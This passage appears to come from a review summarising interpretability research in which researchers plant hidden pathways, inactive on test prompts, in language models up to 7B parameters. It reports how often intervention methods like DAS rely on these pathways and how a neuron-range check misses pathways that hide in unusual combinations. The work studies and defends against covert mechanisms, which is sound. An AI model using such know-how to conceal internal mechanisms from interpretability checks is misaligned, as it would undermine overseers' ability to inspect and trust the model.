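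In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. In a task on choosing "he" or "she", successful patches that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so distance at the patched site was a misleading warning sign in that task.

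DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, they accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share of such successes was at most about 7% in GPT-2 Small, where the natural signal was strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural activity in later MLP layers cut the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while only modestly reducing the number of successes.

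Liu and Chen looked for natural hidden pathways by holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid both the direction DAS normally finds and the site's main direction of variation. On the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes depended heavily on such activity, though Liu and Chen describe these only as candidates.

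This result seems to conflict with the 4,300 off-route sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in unmodified models, but the two studies examined different parts of the model. Liu and Chen held only MLP neurons at the last position, so their check does not cover pathways through attention, which carried most of the off-route effect. They also counted only patches that reversed the answer, and most off-route effects were far too small to do so. When they tested their check on planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, it caught at most 2.6% of the cases.
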